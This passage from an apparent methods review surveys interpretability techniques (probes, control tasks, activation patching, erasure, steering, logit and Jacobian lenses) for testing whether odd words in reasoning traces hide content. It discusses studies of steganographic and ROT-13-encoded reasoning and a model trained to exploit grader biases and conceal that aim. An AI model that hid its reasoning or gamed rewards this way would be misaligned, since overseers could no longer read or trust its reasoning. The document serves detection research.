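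A large gap between the probe and a weak baseline is easy to overinterpret. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) predicted from a trace's first step whether the final answer would be wrong. Their probe reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a TF-IDF classifier. They describe the gap as genuine concealment, which seems too strong because the classifier used only the text of the first step, while the activation also reflected the question. The probe could therefore partly have been detecting hard questions. Yuan and colleagues did find that wrong traces received higher error scores than correct ones on the same problem, but for this model only 18 problems had both kinds of trace. The 95% interval for the probe's AUROC was also wide, from 0.63 to 0.84.

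*Why2Speak* raises a similar problem. Its probes beat a text classifier modestly before the model reasoned and substantially afterwards, but the classifier was given only the input. The reasoning may have stated the decision outright. For an odd word, the text baseline should be given both the prompt and the reasoning, along with the same training labels as the probe.

The probe's margin over the text classifier also depends on the test prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested probes for harmful requests on a set of prompts in which the safe ones deliberately contained alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process. The probes beat the text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on that set, but by as little as 0.03 on a second set.

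A separate baseline should predict the fact from the odd word's identity alone. If knowing whether the model wrote "marinade" or "vantage" predicts the fact as well as the activation does, the word choice itself is a code, which a reader could learn from examples of the text. Training the probe only on activations at "marinade" rules this out, since the word is then the same in every example.

### Controls on the position and the checkpoint

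A probe might do equally well at any word, so the researcher should train the same kind of probe, with the same number of examples, at ordinary words equally far into the trace and at the same stage of the calculation. The researcher should also train probes at the tokens just before and after the odd word. If the probe at the token before "marinade" already gets the same score, the model had the information before it wrote the odd word. A jump in the score at "marinade" that doesn't appear at matched ordinary words would be much more interesting.

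The last control uses the checkpoint from before RLVR. The researcher runs it on the same finished traces, records its activations at the same words and trains a new probe on them. If the new probe does as well as the original, the odd word didn't need to acquire a meaning during RLVR for a probe to recover the fact there. If it does worse, the reason may be that the odd text is unlike the text the earlier checkpoint was trained on, so this control also needs matched ordinary words from the same traces.

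Reusing the original probe would be riskier, because training can change how a model represents a fact without removing it. Tsatsos found that the direction separating harmful from harmless requests rotated by 17° to 35° between base models and their successors, although in this case the old probes kept almost all their accuracy. The two checkpoints also have to differ enough to be worth comparing. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that activations in the available reinforcement-learning checkpoints were almost identical to those in their base models, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998.

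Even if a probe scores the same before and after RLVR, training may have changed how the model uses the information. Laubrock found that several base models answered questions about negated statements poorly even though probes could recover the truth almost perfectly, and that post-training fixed the answers. The small models trained by Sullivan and Koller would be convenient for trying this control because the code is public and each RLVR run has a supervised counterpart, although their drift is mild.

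### When the probe learns the task by itself

A flexible enough probe can learn almost any task from activations that merely identify the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict these random tags. A probe can do this only by memorising which tag goes with which word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

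A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's 0.1-point advantage on the real tags is poor evidence that the activations contain more grammar than the linear probe detected. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, a popular way to reduce overfitting, did not reliably raise selectivity.

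*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes, but Pimentel and colleagues criticise their design. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has a single fixed tag in the control task, so they argue that the control rewards pure memorisation and bears little resemblance to language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests suggested the opposite.

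The original method also fails for a single odd word, because every "marinade" would receive the same random label. Mehrafarin and Konstas assign a random label to each position in the trace instead, which would still work. For LLaMA, control probes reached an average AUROC of 0.62 on this task, so the activations contained some information about position, but much less than would be needed to explain the real probes' 0.84.

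Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard the probe had to work. They imagine that Alice must send Bob the labels for a set of activations that both of them have. She sends the first block of labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total length in bits is

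L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ( next block of labels | its activations )

where K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first block and θᵢ is the probe after i rounds of training. If the activations encode the fact clearly, the probe learns it from few examples and the later blocks are cheap to send. Random labels take much longer to learn.

On ELMo's lowest layer, a neural probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). Description length showed the expected difference, with 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe settings, accuracy on this layer was misleading in eight and description length in none. For an odd word, a researcher could compare the description length for a classifier given only the text with the length for one given both the text and the activation. The difference would estimate how much usable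 information the activation adds, taking into account how hard it is to learn to extract.

### A published probe design

Jia and Mu (2026) combine these parts in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, though on ordinary English traces. They took correct traces, altered one step (for example, changing three apples to seven), cut the trace there and let the model continue. The model either ignored the change, corrected it explicitly or followed it to a wrong answer. They trained probes to predict which of these the model would do, so the target was a type of behaviour, not hidden content.

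The main model was Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google. At each of its 42 layers, Jia and Mu recorded activations before, at and after the altered point and joined them into one vector of 10,752 numbers. They reduced this to 128 numbers by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. At layer 22, these 128 numbers retained 52.7% of the variance, and a faint code could easily be in the part they discarded. They trained a linear probe and a small neural network on 2,000 continuations, using five-fold cross-validation with all of a question's continuations in the same fold.

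The best linear probe detected ignored changes with 79.4% accuracy, 12.2 points better than always guessing the more common outcome. A neural probe detected errors that carried through to the answer with 86.2% accuracy. On the three-way task, the neural probe reached 75.3%, 8.1 points better than always guessing the most common class. The linear probe scored about 7 points lower, barely better than that guess. These are the best scores across 42 layers, and a constant guess is a much weaker baseline than a classifier that reads the text.

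Removing any one of the three positions lowered the score by at most 1.8 points. If a probe at an odd word gave this result, that would count against the word having a special role, because its neighbours could almost entirely replace it.

The labels mattered more than the probe. When Jia and Mu first labelled the behaviour with keyword rules, the three-way probe scored 99.9%. Accuracy fell to 75.0% when a language model relabelled the same data. The rules had partly reflected the type of alteration, and the probe had learned to detect that. On 198 continuations labelled by a person, the probe for ignored changes scored 66.7%, compared with 60.6% for always guessing that the model had ignored the change. A label such as "the model is concealing something" would have the same problem, so a fact that a program can calculate is a safer target.

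### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A probe at "marinade" predicts with 82% accuracy whether an intermediate result is even. A strong language model that reads the prompt and the trace up to that point reaches 78%, and a probe at a matched ordinary word reaches 81%. All three use the same 200 test questions, with one odd word from each.

The standard error of an accuracy a on n questions is √(a(1 − a)/n), which gives 2.7 points for the odd-word probe and 2.9 for the text baseline. If the two accuracies are treated as independent, their 4-point difference has a standard error of √(2.7² + 2.9²), or 4.0 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, from −3.8 to 11.8 points.

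Both were tested on the same questions, so a paired comparison is usually more precise. It depends on the questions where they disagree, and the counts of those might be as follows.

| | Text baseline right | Text baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Odd-word probe right | 150 | 14 |
| Odd-word probe wrong | 6 | 30 |

The standard error of the difference is now 2.2 points, and the interval runs from −0.3 to 8.3. Of the 20 disagreements, 14 favour the probe. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 12% of the time, so the result is suggestive at best. The same accuracies could have come from eight disagreements that all favoured the probe, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Researchers should therefore report the disagreements as well as the two accuracies.

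Even that stronger result would not single out the odd word, because the probe at the ordinary word does nearly as well. The two probes differ by a net two questions out of 200. If those were their only disagreements, both would favor the same probe by chance half the time. If the probes disagreed on a tenth of the questions, it would take about 3,800 test questions for the 95% confidence interval on a one-point gap to exclude zero. At most, the example could show that the model had worked something out before writing it down, which is normal and not specific to "marinade".

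*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports a similar comparison. It tested whether activations in Qwen3-8B, an open model acting as an agent, revealed the state of file locks better than the transcript did. Probes averaged 0.79 in balanced accuracy, which weights each lock state equally, and TF-IDF averaged 0.77. The paired difference was 1.6 points (interval −0.4 to 3.7). A program that replayed the recorded actions did better than both.

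### What a failed probe leaves open

A probe that scores no better than its baselines may have had the wrong target. If "marinade" marks an approach the model has abandoned, a probe for the next intermediate value could fail even though the word carries content. A probe can also fail because it had too few examples. Researchers can check the procedure by running it on a fact that must be present, such as a number the model has just written. If the probe misses that too, its failure on the odd word is weak evidence that the word carries no content.

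The code may also be nonlinear, like the odd-sum example. A neural probe could then detect content that a linear probe misses, and the 7-point advantage in Jia and Mu's three-way task suggests that this can matter. But neural probes are better at memorising, so they need stricter controls and more data.

Another possibility is that the model represents the fact differently from one question to the next. On a causal-judgment task in Qwen 2.5 7B, Mehrafarin and Konstas's probe scored 0.52, close to chance. But when they built a separate direction for each question from the same activations and turned the model's activation towards it, the model's accuracy rose from 56% to 86%. They used the correct answers to build those directions, so this is weak evidence that the model already had the answer. It does show that activations can be useful for individual questions even when a probe finds no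 boundary that works across questions.

Finally, the content may be spread over many positions, with too little at any one of them for a probe to detect. Researchers can give a probe several neighbouring activations at once, as Jia and Mu did, or they can follow Boppana and colleagues and use an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each position. Success would show only that the passage carries the fact. To find out whether the odd words contributed, the researcher would have to remove their activations from the probe's input and retrain it.

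## Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

A model may never use a fact that a probe recovers at "marinade". Later layers respond strongly to some directions in an activation and hardly at all to others. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) estimates that, in four open models, the output is effectively sensitive to only 23 to 47 of several thousand directions at a typical position, and that these directions vary with the context. A probe can recover a fact encoded outside those directions.

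A probe can find information that the model does not use. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, found a clear example in BERT. A linear probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet BERT predicted words just as well after the team erased this information. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such information epiphenomenal, meaning it is present in the activations but has no causal connection to the output. To rule this out for an odd word, researchers have to change the activations at that word and see whether the model's answer changes.

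### Copying activations from another run

Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations in one run with activations from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and replaces some of the activations with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris", the saved activations carried the landmark or its location. The prompts differ only in the landmark, so the patch can't have worked by changing the language or the type of question.

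To apply this method to the parcel example, a researcher could take two runs with the same trace, "Need zone first. Marinade. Check table.", where one parcel weighs 30 kilograms and the other 70. The researcher then copies the activations at "Marinade" from the 70-kilogram run into the 30-kilogram run. If the model gives the postage for 70 kilograms, later steps used what was stored at that word. This is much better evidence than a drop in accuracy, because random damage would rarely produce the exact postage for the other parcel. Repeating the patch at "Check" would show whether an ordinary word has the same effect.

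If the answer stays the same after the patch at "Marinade", the model may have ignored that word or reread the weight in the prompt. The researcher could then patch the activations at the weight in the prompt, with and without the patch at "Marinade", while holding all other activations fixed. If the answer changes only when both are patched, the odd word held a copy of the weight that the model could use.

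Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the direction of copying matters. Copying activations from a successful run into a failing one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether they are necessary. If the model needs two pieces of information together, restoring only one has no effect, but damaging either causes failure. If either piece is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but damaging only one has no effect. Some models also have backup components that take over after damage, and in one study these compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers often describe a sufficient set of activations as "the" mechanism, although other routes may work equally well.

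The choice of layer to patch also affects the result. Each layer computes keys and values from the vector it receives, so a patch after layer 20 changes only what later positions read from layer 21 upwards. Those positions may already have read the information in earlier layers. *Bypassing the Rationale* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) gives this as a reason why a patch in a late layer can have no effect even though the model used the reasoning earlier. For an odd word, it is safer to patch every layer.

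Sathyanarayanan and colleagues copied activations from runs without written reasoning into the positions of the reasoning. They compared the resulting drop in the answer's log-probability, Δ_cot, with the drop from patching equally many random positions elsewhere, Δ_ctrl. Apart from safeguards against tiny drops, their score is

CMI = max(0, Δ_cot − Δ_ctrl) / (Δ_cot + Δ_ctrl)

Its average over layers ranged from 0 for Qwen3-4B to 0.12 for a small Phi model. The individual scores may be unreliable, because phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B have identical results in every column, which looks like a copying error. The random patches are still a good control to use when testing odd words.

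### Single words from a reasoning trace

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) used patching to test whether single tokens of a trace carry enough information to solve a problem. They ran two open models on GSM8K twice, once asking for step-by-step reasoning and once for the answer alone. They then copied the residual stream at one token of the reasoning into the same layer at the last position of the answer-only prompt, and let the model continue.

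LLaMA 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with reasoning and 8.7% without, while Qwen 2.5 7B solved 89.2% and 19.8%. At least one patch produced the right answer for 99.5% of problems in LLaMA and 99.7% in Qwen, often even when the original reasoning had gone wrong. Finding that patch requires knowing the answer, and a typical LLaMA trace has nearly 3,000 possible patches, so no one could achieve these accuracies in practice. Individual patches succeeded about 20% to 34% of the time, depending on the model and layer depth.

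Tokens of ordinary language worked better than mathematical ones:

| Token copied from the reasoning | Success in LLaMA | Success in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs | 41.8% | 47.4% |
| People and things in the problem | 36.1% | 39.6% |
| Unclassified words, such as "the" | 30.5% | 34.5% |
| Results of calculations | 19.2% | 11.9% |
| Numbers used in calculations | 13.2% | 11.5% |

Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that language tokens encode richer information for solving the task. But the answer-only run still includes the whole question, so a patch may help by prompting the model to solve the problem from scratch. In LLaMA, patches succeeded 62.5% of the time when they led to a full written solution and 10.8% when they led to a bare answer. Patches from verbs often led to a full solution, despite the instruction not to show any steps, while patches from numbers mostly led to a bare answer.

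The results at the last layer support this more modest interpretation. A vector patched in there goes straight to the output matrix and never enters the KV cache, so it can only determine the first token of the response. Qwen's success rate still peaked at this layer, at 35.3%. The right first word may have been enough to lead the model to the correct answer. In one LLaMA example, a last-layer patch from the verb "increases" made the model begin "increases the value of the house" and go on to find the right profit.

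As a control, Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced successful patches with random vectors of the same length, and 20.7% still worked. This shows that a patch's content usually matters, but a random vector is unlikely to produce a sensible opening word. A stricter control would force the same opening word without patching the activations. The opening word probably doesn't explain everything, since patches from numbers did worse even when they led to a full solution. For "marinade", copying between different problems, as in the parcel example, would avoid most of this difficulty.

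### Erasing the fact

Elazar and colleagues' method, amnesic probing, removes the fact from the activation and leaves as much of the rest as possible. For a yes-or-no fact, the researcher trains a linear probe, takes the unit vector u along its weights, and subtracts that component from the activation h:

h′ = h − (u · h) u

Another probe may still find the fact along a different direction, so the researcher trains one on h′ and subtracts again. This repeats until no linear probe does noticeably better than guessing the most common answer. The model then continues from the edited activation.

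Any large edit to a model's activations can hurt its performance, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any directions were removed, BERT's accuracy was about 94%, which is high because it could see the words it had to predict.

| Erased property | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasing | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
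| Grammatical relation | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Erasing part-of-speech information did far more harm than removing random dimensions, which is good evidence that BERT used it. The results for grammatical relations are harder to interpret, because removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions ruins the model whichever dimensions are removed. How well a probe could predict a property did not correlate significantly with how much BERT relied on it.

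The odd word "marinade" would pass this test if erasing an intermediate result there lowered the accuracy of the final answer more than random removal did, and more than the same erasure at matched ordinary words. The drop could still come from losing something correlated with the result. For example, if odd-numbered intermediate results occur mainly in hard problems, erasing whether a result is odd or even also erases some information about the problem's difficulty. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by restoring the erased property and retraining the model's later layers. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage.

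If erasure has no effect, the fact may have survived in a nonlinear form, or later layers may have rebuilt it. After Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. A reasoning model can also get the fact from other positions. Finding enough training data is also hard. Elazar and colleagues trained their probes on 100,000 tokens, and few collections of traces contain nearly that many odd words.

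### Pushing the activation towards another value

Steering moves the activation along a chosen direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use

h′ = h + a‖h‖w

where w is a unit vector and a sets the strength. If w points from "even" towards "odd", steering at "marinade" should make the model continue as if its intermediate result were odd. A matching change in the final answer would show that this direction can influence the calculation.

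The probe's own weights are a poor choice for w. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions, from the one that best separates two classes to the plain difference between the classes' average activations. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for probing was. Shafran and Geva restricted probes to directions that affect the output, which improved steering by 17% to 118% and lowered detection accuracy by only 3%. They also found that a direction that promotes a concept in one context can suppress it in another. If steering along a probe's weights fails, that is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the fact the probe detects.

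A successful steering result needs a control because a strong push in any direction can change behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction shifted the measured behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The probe's direction still moved it 18 to 34 points further than the random one, whichever way the researchers pushed. Sadeghi and Becker compare directions at strengths that disturb the model's predictions on neutral sentences equally, so that no direction appears more effective merely because it causes more disruption.

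Mehrafarin and Konstas used the correct answers to build a separate steering direction for each question. Across 25 tasks, these directions raised LLaMA's average accuracy from 46% to 85%, above the 69% it reached with written reasoning. But on a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes, such a direction may only make the model write "yes". Directions averaged over a whole task gave no improvement, so the results don't show that the model already had a general way of reaching the answers.

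### Changes that work by an abnormal route

An intervention can also produce the expected answer through a part of the model that plays no role in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range. The shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can activate a dormant pathway.

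*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates the problem with a tiny network. One hidden unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output, while another feeds into the output but is normally inactive. Patching along a direction that combines them makes the inactive unit vary with the input and changes the output, although neither unit contributes to the normal calculation. Comparing the result with that of patching the whole activation can expose such cases. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) recounts an example in which patching one direction reduced a model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while patching the whole component increased it by 8%.

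How often this happens in practice is unclear. Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, then ran an algorithm that searches for directions with the expected effect. On a pronoun task, 81% to 100% of the algorithm's successes depended mainly on the planted pathways, at least for the three types that were easiest to detect. The usual check, which measures how far an edited activation lies from natural ones, did worse than chance at spotting these cases. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes showed signs of a similar problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% showed such signs on a grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions that normally matter. When testing an odd word, it makes sense to start by patching whole activations between natural runs and to distrust any single direction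 that has a larger effect than the whole patch.

### Similar probe scores, different dependence on the text

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* compares probes with a causal test that changes the text instead of the activations. The researchers corrupted one reasoning step, for example by changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", and cut off everything after it. They then measured the model's margin M, the score it gives the correct answer minus the score of the best wrong one, after scaling for differences between models. Their measure, normalised logit difference decay, is the percentage of the margin that the model loses:

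NLDD = 100 × (M_clean − M_corrupt) / |M_clean|

A score of 100 means the margin has vanished. A negative score means the model favours the correct answer more strongly after the corruption.

The researchers also trained probes to predict the final true-or-false answer to logic puzzles about invented creatures. These probes were almost equally accurate in all three models, but the models depended on their written reasoning to very different degrees.

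| Model on the logic puzzles | Task accuracy | Probe accuracy | NLDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 100% | 91.7% | 84.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 91.8% | 20.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 91.7% | −52.5 |

Gemma may have worked out the answer from the question alone, in which case its probe detected an answer that didn't depend on the steps. A positive NLDD is harder to interpret, because both the corrupted step and the missing later steps could lower the margin. Cutting the trace at the same point without corrupting it would separate the two effects. The study also reports that steps matter most about 70% to 85% of the way through a trace, but its own step counts put the peaks anywhere from 63% to 100%.

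In the bracket task, a probe recovered the number of open brackets from Gemma's activations with 82% accuracy, although Gemma never gave the right final answer. The researchers interpret this as information that the model holds but cannot use. The evidence for this is weak. Each reasoning step states the number of open brackets in words, so the probe may only have detected a number in the text. Knowing that number also doesn't reveal which type of bracket to close next. The researchers allowed only ten tokens of output, which may have cut off some answers.

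### When the decoder does the work

A decoder more powerful than a linear probe can recover whole sentences, but it may also do some of the reasoning itself. A 2025 forum post, *Steganography via internal activations is already possible in small language models*, describes training Llama-3.2-3B together with a decoder called a Translator. The model had to write a few sentences on a topic such as 6G research while secretly solving a pair of equations. The Translator took the final-layer activations over those sentences and recovered nearly complete step-by-step solutions, though always with at least one miscalculation.

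The model seemed to be solving the equations while it wrote about something else. To check, the researchers replaced its activations at parts of the prompt with those of the original, untrained model. When they replaced the activations at the equations but left those at the following line break unchanged, the decoded solution had wrong numbers but kept its structure. When they replaced only the activations at the line break, the decoded solution became incoherent. The model had therefore done the main calculation, or at least gathered what it needed, before it began the public answer. It then copied the information into the activations at its sentences, where no hidden reasoning took place. A commenter objected that this was ordinary calculation, not steganography.

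A decoder reading the activations at "marinade" could likewise recover a result that the model had already worked out at the end of the prompt. Patching the activations at the end of the prompt would show whether the result came from there, and patching those at "marinade" would show whether the final answer depended on the copy at that word.

Even the copy might contain less than the decoder's output suggests. Suppose the activations held only the numbers in 7x + y = 20 and 10x + 7y = 62. A powerful enough decoder could multiply the first equation by seven, subtract the second to get 39x = 78, and write x = 2. Training would reward this just as much as reading off a finished solution. The post reports that none of the Translators could solve the equations alone, but leaves open how powerful one would have to be to start solving the problem instead of decoding it. A linear Translator did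 only slightly worse than a small neural network of the same design, which is mild evidence that those two were mostly decoding.

Joint training also changes the model to suit the decoder, so anyone studying existing odd words would have to freeze the model and train only the decoder. A useful control would be to train the same decoder on activations that contain the problem but not its solution, such as those from an early layer over the question. If the decoder learns to produce the solution from these, its success at "marinade" is poor evidence that the model had solved the problem at that word.

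## Turning activations into words when nobody knows what to look for

A probe needs a target chosen in advance, which is a serious restriction for a word like "marinade" because nobody knows whether it would stand for an intermediate result, an abandoned approach or a remark about the grader. Other methods turn an activation into words without needing a target. The simplest multiplies the activation by one matrix and lists the most likely words, while the most elaborate trains a second language model to write a description. The description is easier to understand than a list of words, but it is also more likely to be made up.

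### The logit lens

At its last layer, a model multiplies the residual stream by an output matrix, W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same matrix to an activation h from an earlier layer ℓ:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm(h_ℓ) )

Here norm is the rescaling that the model itself applies just before the output matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, giving a ranked list of words. As *U-Space* (2026) explains, the method treats the remaining layers as if they changed nothing. This approximation is reasonable near the end of the model but poor near the beginning, where the list is often just word fragments.

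The activation at one token mainly serves to predict the next token. A researcher looking for a plain word that "marinade" has replaced would therefore apply the lens at the token before "marinade", because applying it at "marinade" itself mostly shows what the model will write next.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure what the later layers do instead of ignoring them. If one number in the activation at layer ℓ and position t increases slightly, the change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer vectors at t and at later positions. A Jacobian is the table of these effects, with an entry for every pair of input and output numbers. Gurnee and colleagues average it over many prompts and positions:

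J_ℓ = E [ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], with t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ) )

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, this is the logit lens. The average includes later positions, so the list also contains words that the activation makes the model more likely to write later. The averaging used 1,000 stretches of text, though ten were enough to beat the older lenses.

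One experiment comes close to the case of an odd word. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", the Jacobian lens listed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the last few layers the rest of the word "crookedly". The activation at an unrelated word can therefore contain both an intermediate result and an answer, and a method that isn't told what to look for can find them. But the prompt told the model to do the sum, and nothing the model wrote depended on the result.

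Other experiments tested whether the model uses the listed words. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider". When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps made the answer that fits the new word the model's first choice 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

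The Jacobian lens recovered known intermediate steps better than the logit lens on six sets of problems, modestly on two and substantially on the other four. It also did better on a model that had learned to exploit the biases of the systems that grade responses during training, and to hide this aim from users. At the start of the model's responses, the Jacobian lens's top 25 words included "reward" and "bias", even on unrelated prompts, while the logit lens showed neither word.

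The lens works only in part of the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* puts the most informative layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at roughly 38% to 92% of its depth. *U-Space* describes a later variant, the R-lens, that reads earlier layers more cleanly. Each item on the list is also a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Some lists make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether those lists are noise or contain something they don't recognise. A list like that at "marinade" would leave open whether the word hides content.

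The absence of a word is also weak evidence. When Sonnet continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it breaks each line in about the right place, so it must be tracking the length. But no numbers appear in the Jacobian lens unless a question requires the model to use the count for something else. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that well-practised calculations can bypass the representations the lens reads. They warn that a misaligned behaviour might also bypass them after enough reinforcement, and the same could be true of a habit of writing "marinade" that survived long RLVR training.

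*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, judges the method limited but useful, for instance for generating hypotheses about unusual behaviour. That seems the right role for it here. If "nine" keeps appearing at "marinade", the researcher has a target for a probe and a reason to try patching.

### A model that reasons in cipher

Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, tested whether the logit lens can recover a whole reasoning trace that people can't read. They cite GPT-5's use of "marinade" as a sign of such reasoning, but they ran their experiment on a known code, ROT-13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, so "Paris" becomes "Cnevf". They couldn't get any open model to reason legibly in ROT-13 on request, so they trained one to do so.

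They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open reasoning model with 70 billion parameters. They collected its responses to ordinary user prompts, converted the reasoning into ROT-13, left the answers in English, and fine-tuned the model on 85,500 of these examples. The fine-tuning added a small correction to the weights within each layer and left the output matrix unchanged.

They then asked the model 50 questions that each require two intermediate steps, such as naming the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. For that question, the model had to identify Sally Ride and then California. It answered 72% of the questions correctly. Its traces contained the right person's name 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7% of the time, allowing for typos.

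The 72% is approximate because the answer key contains mistakes. It says Ralph Bunche was from Georgia, though he was born in Detroit, and it twice gives New York as the birthplace of Elizabeth Blackwell, who was born in England. These errors don't affect the decoding results, which depend on how well the decoded text matches the model's own trace.

From the middle layers on, the logit lens increasingly showed the English word that the model was about to write in cipher. The probability of the correct translation peaked near layer 58 of 80.

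To reconstruct whole traces, Fang and Marks took the lens's top word at each token and dropped repeats. They gave the list to Llama-8B, a small language model, and asked it to restore the original paragraph. A larger model, Llama-70B, then scored the restored paragraph from 0 to 10 for similarity to the true trace. The best version also discarded words below a confidence threshold.

For a question about the US president in 1905, the list from layer 40 begins "cul IL autiful Molly ahoma asked". With the confidence threshold, the list from layer 58 includes "so figure out capital city state where US president 190 was born". This is close to the model's true opening, which restates the question.

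The grader scored layer 58 much higher than layer 40. Averaging layers 54 to 62 added very little, but the confidence threshold improved the results significantly. Fang and Marks used two baselines, the raw ROT-13 text and a pair of traces from different questions. The second is harder to beat, because the answer to every question is a state capital and any two traces share much of their wording.

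The paraphrasing step can invent content. In a trace about Hillary Clinton, the lens produced the fragment "Cond" several times. The paraphraser turned this into Condoleezza Rice serving under George W. Bush, though the trace mentions neither of them. In the trace about Sally Ride, a fragment about the 1980s became the true statement that she was born in 1951, which the small model must have supplied from its own knowledge. When decoding odd words this way, it is safer to read the raw list before the paragraph.

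The method was also not fully unsupervised, because Fang and Marks knew the cipher and could measure which layer translated it best. With an unknown code, a researcher might have to choose the layer whose output reads most sensibly, which could favour fluent text over accurate text. The choice of layer probably mattered little here, since averaging the neighbouring layers gave about the same score.

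In an appendix, Fang and Marks built a simple probe for each person and state. They recorded the model's activation at the end of a name written in plain English, such as "Sally Ride", and subtracted its activations for random words. They then measured the cosine similarity between this vector and each activation in the encoded trace. The similarity peaked where the trace mentioned that person or state, and the contrast with a random control was greatest around layer 20. The model therefore represented encoded names much as it represents plain ones, many layers before the one where the logit lens worked best.

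### From a cipher to odd words

Every ROT-13 word has an English original, and the model learned the cipher from translations of its own English reasoning. The easiest solution was probably to keep reasoning in English and change the spelling at the end. Fang and Marks acknowledge that their light fine-tuning may have favoured this solution, and that RLVR could produce codes that don't map easily onto English. If "marinade" marks an abandoned approach or just fills space, there is no hidden English word for a lens to recover.

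Some evidence suggests that models rely on English in their middle layers even without such training. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) cites earlier work in which multilingual models passed through an English-like representation before writing in another language. Gurnee and colleagues found the same when they asked Sonnet in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The Jacobian lens showed "big" in English, and swapping "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to the word for "long". This makes the ROT-13 result look less like an accident of fine-tuning. But a habit that formed during RLVR may have no English equivalent, unlike the Chinese word for "big".

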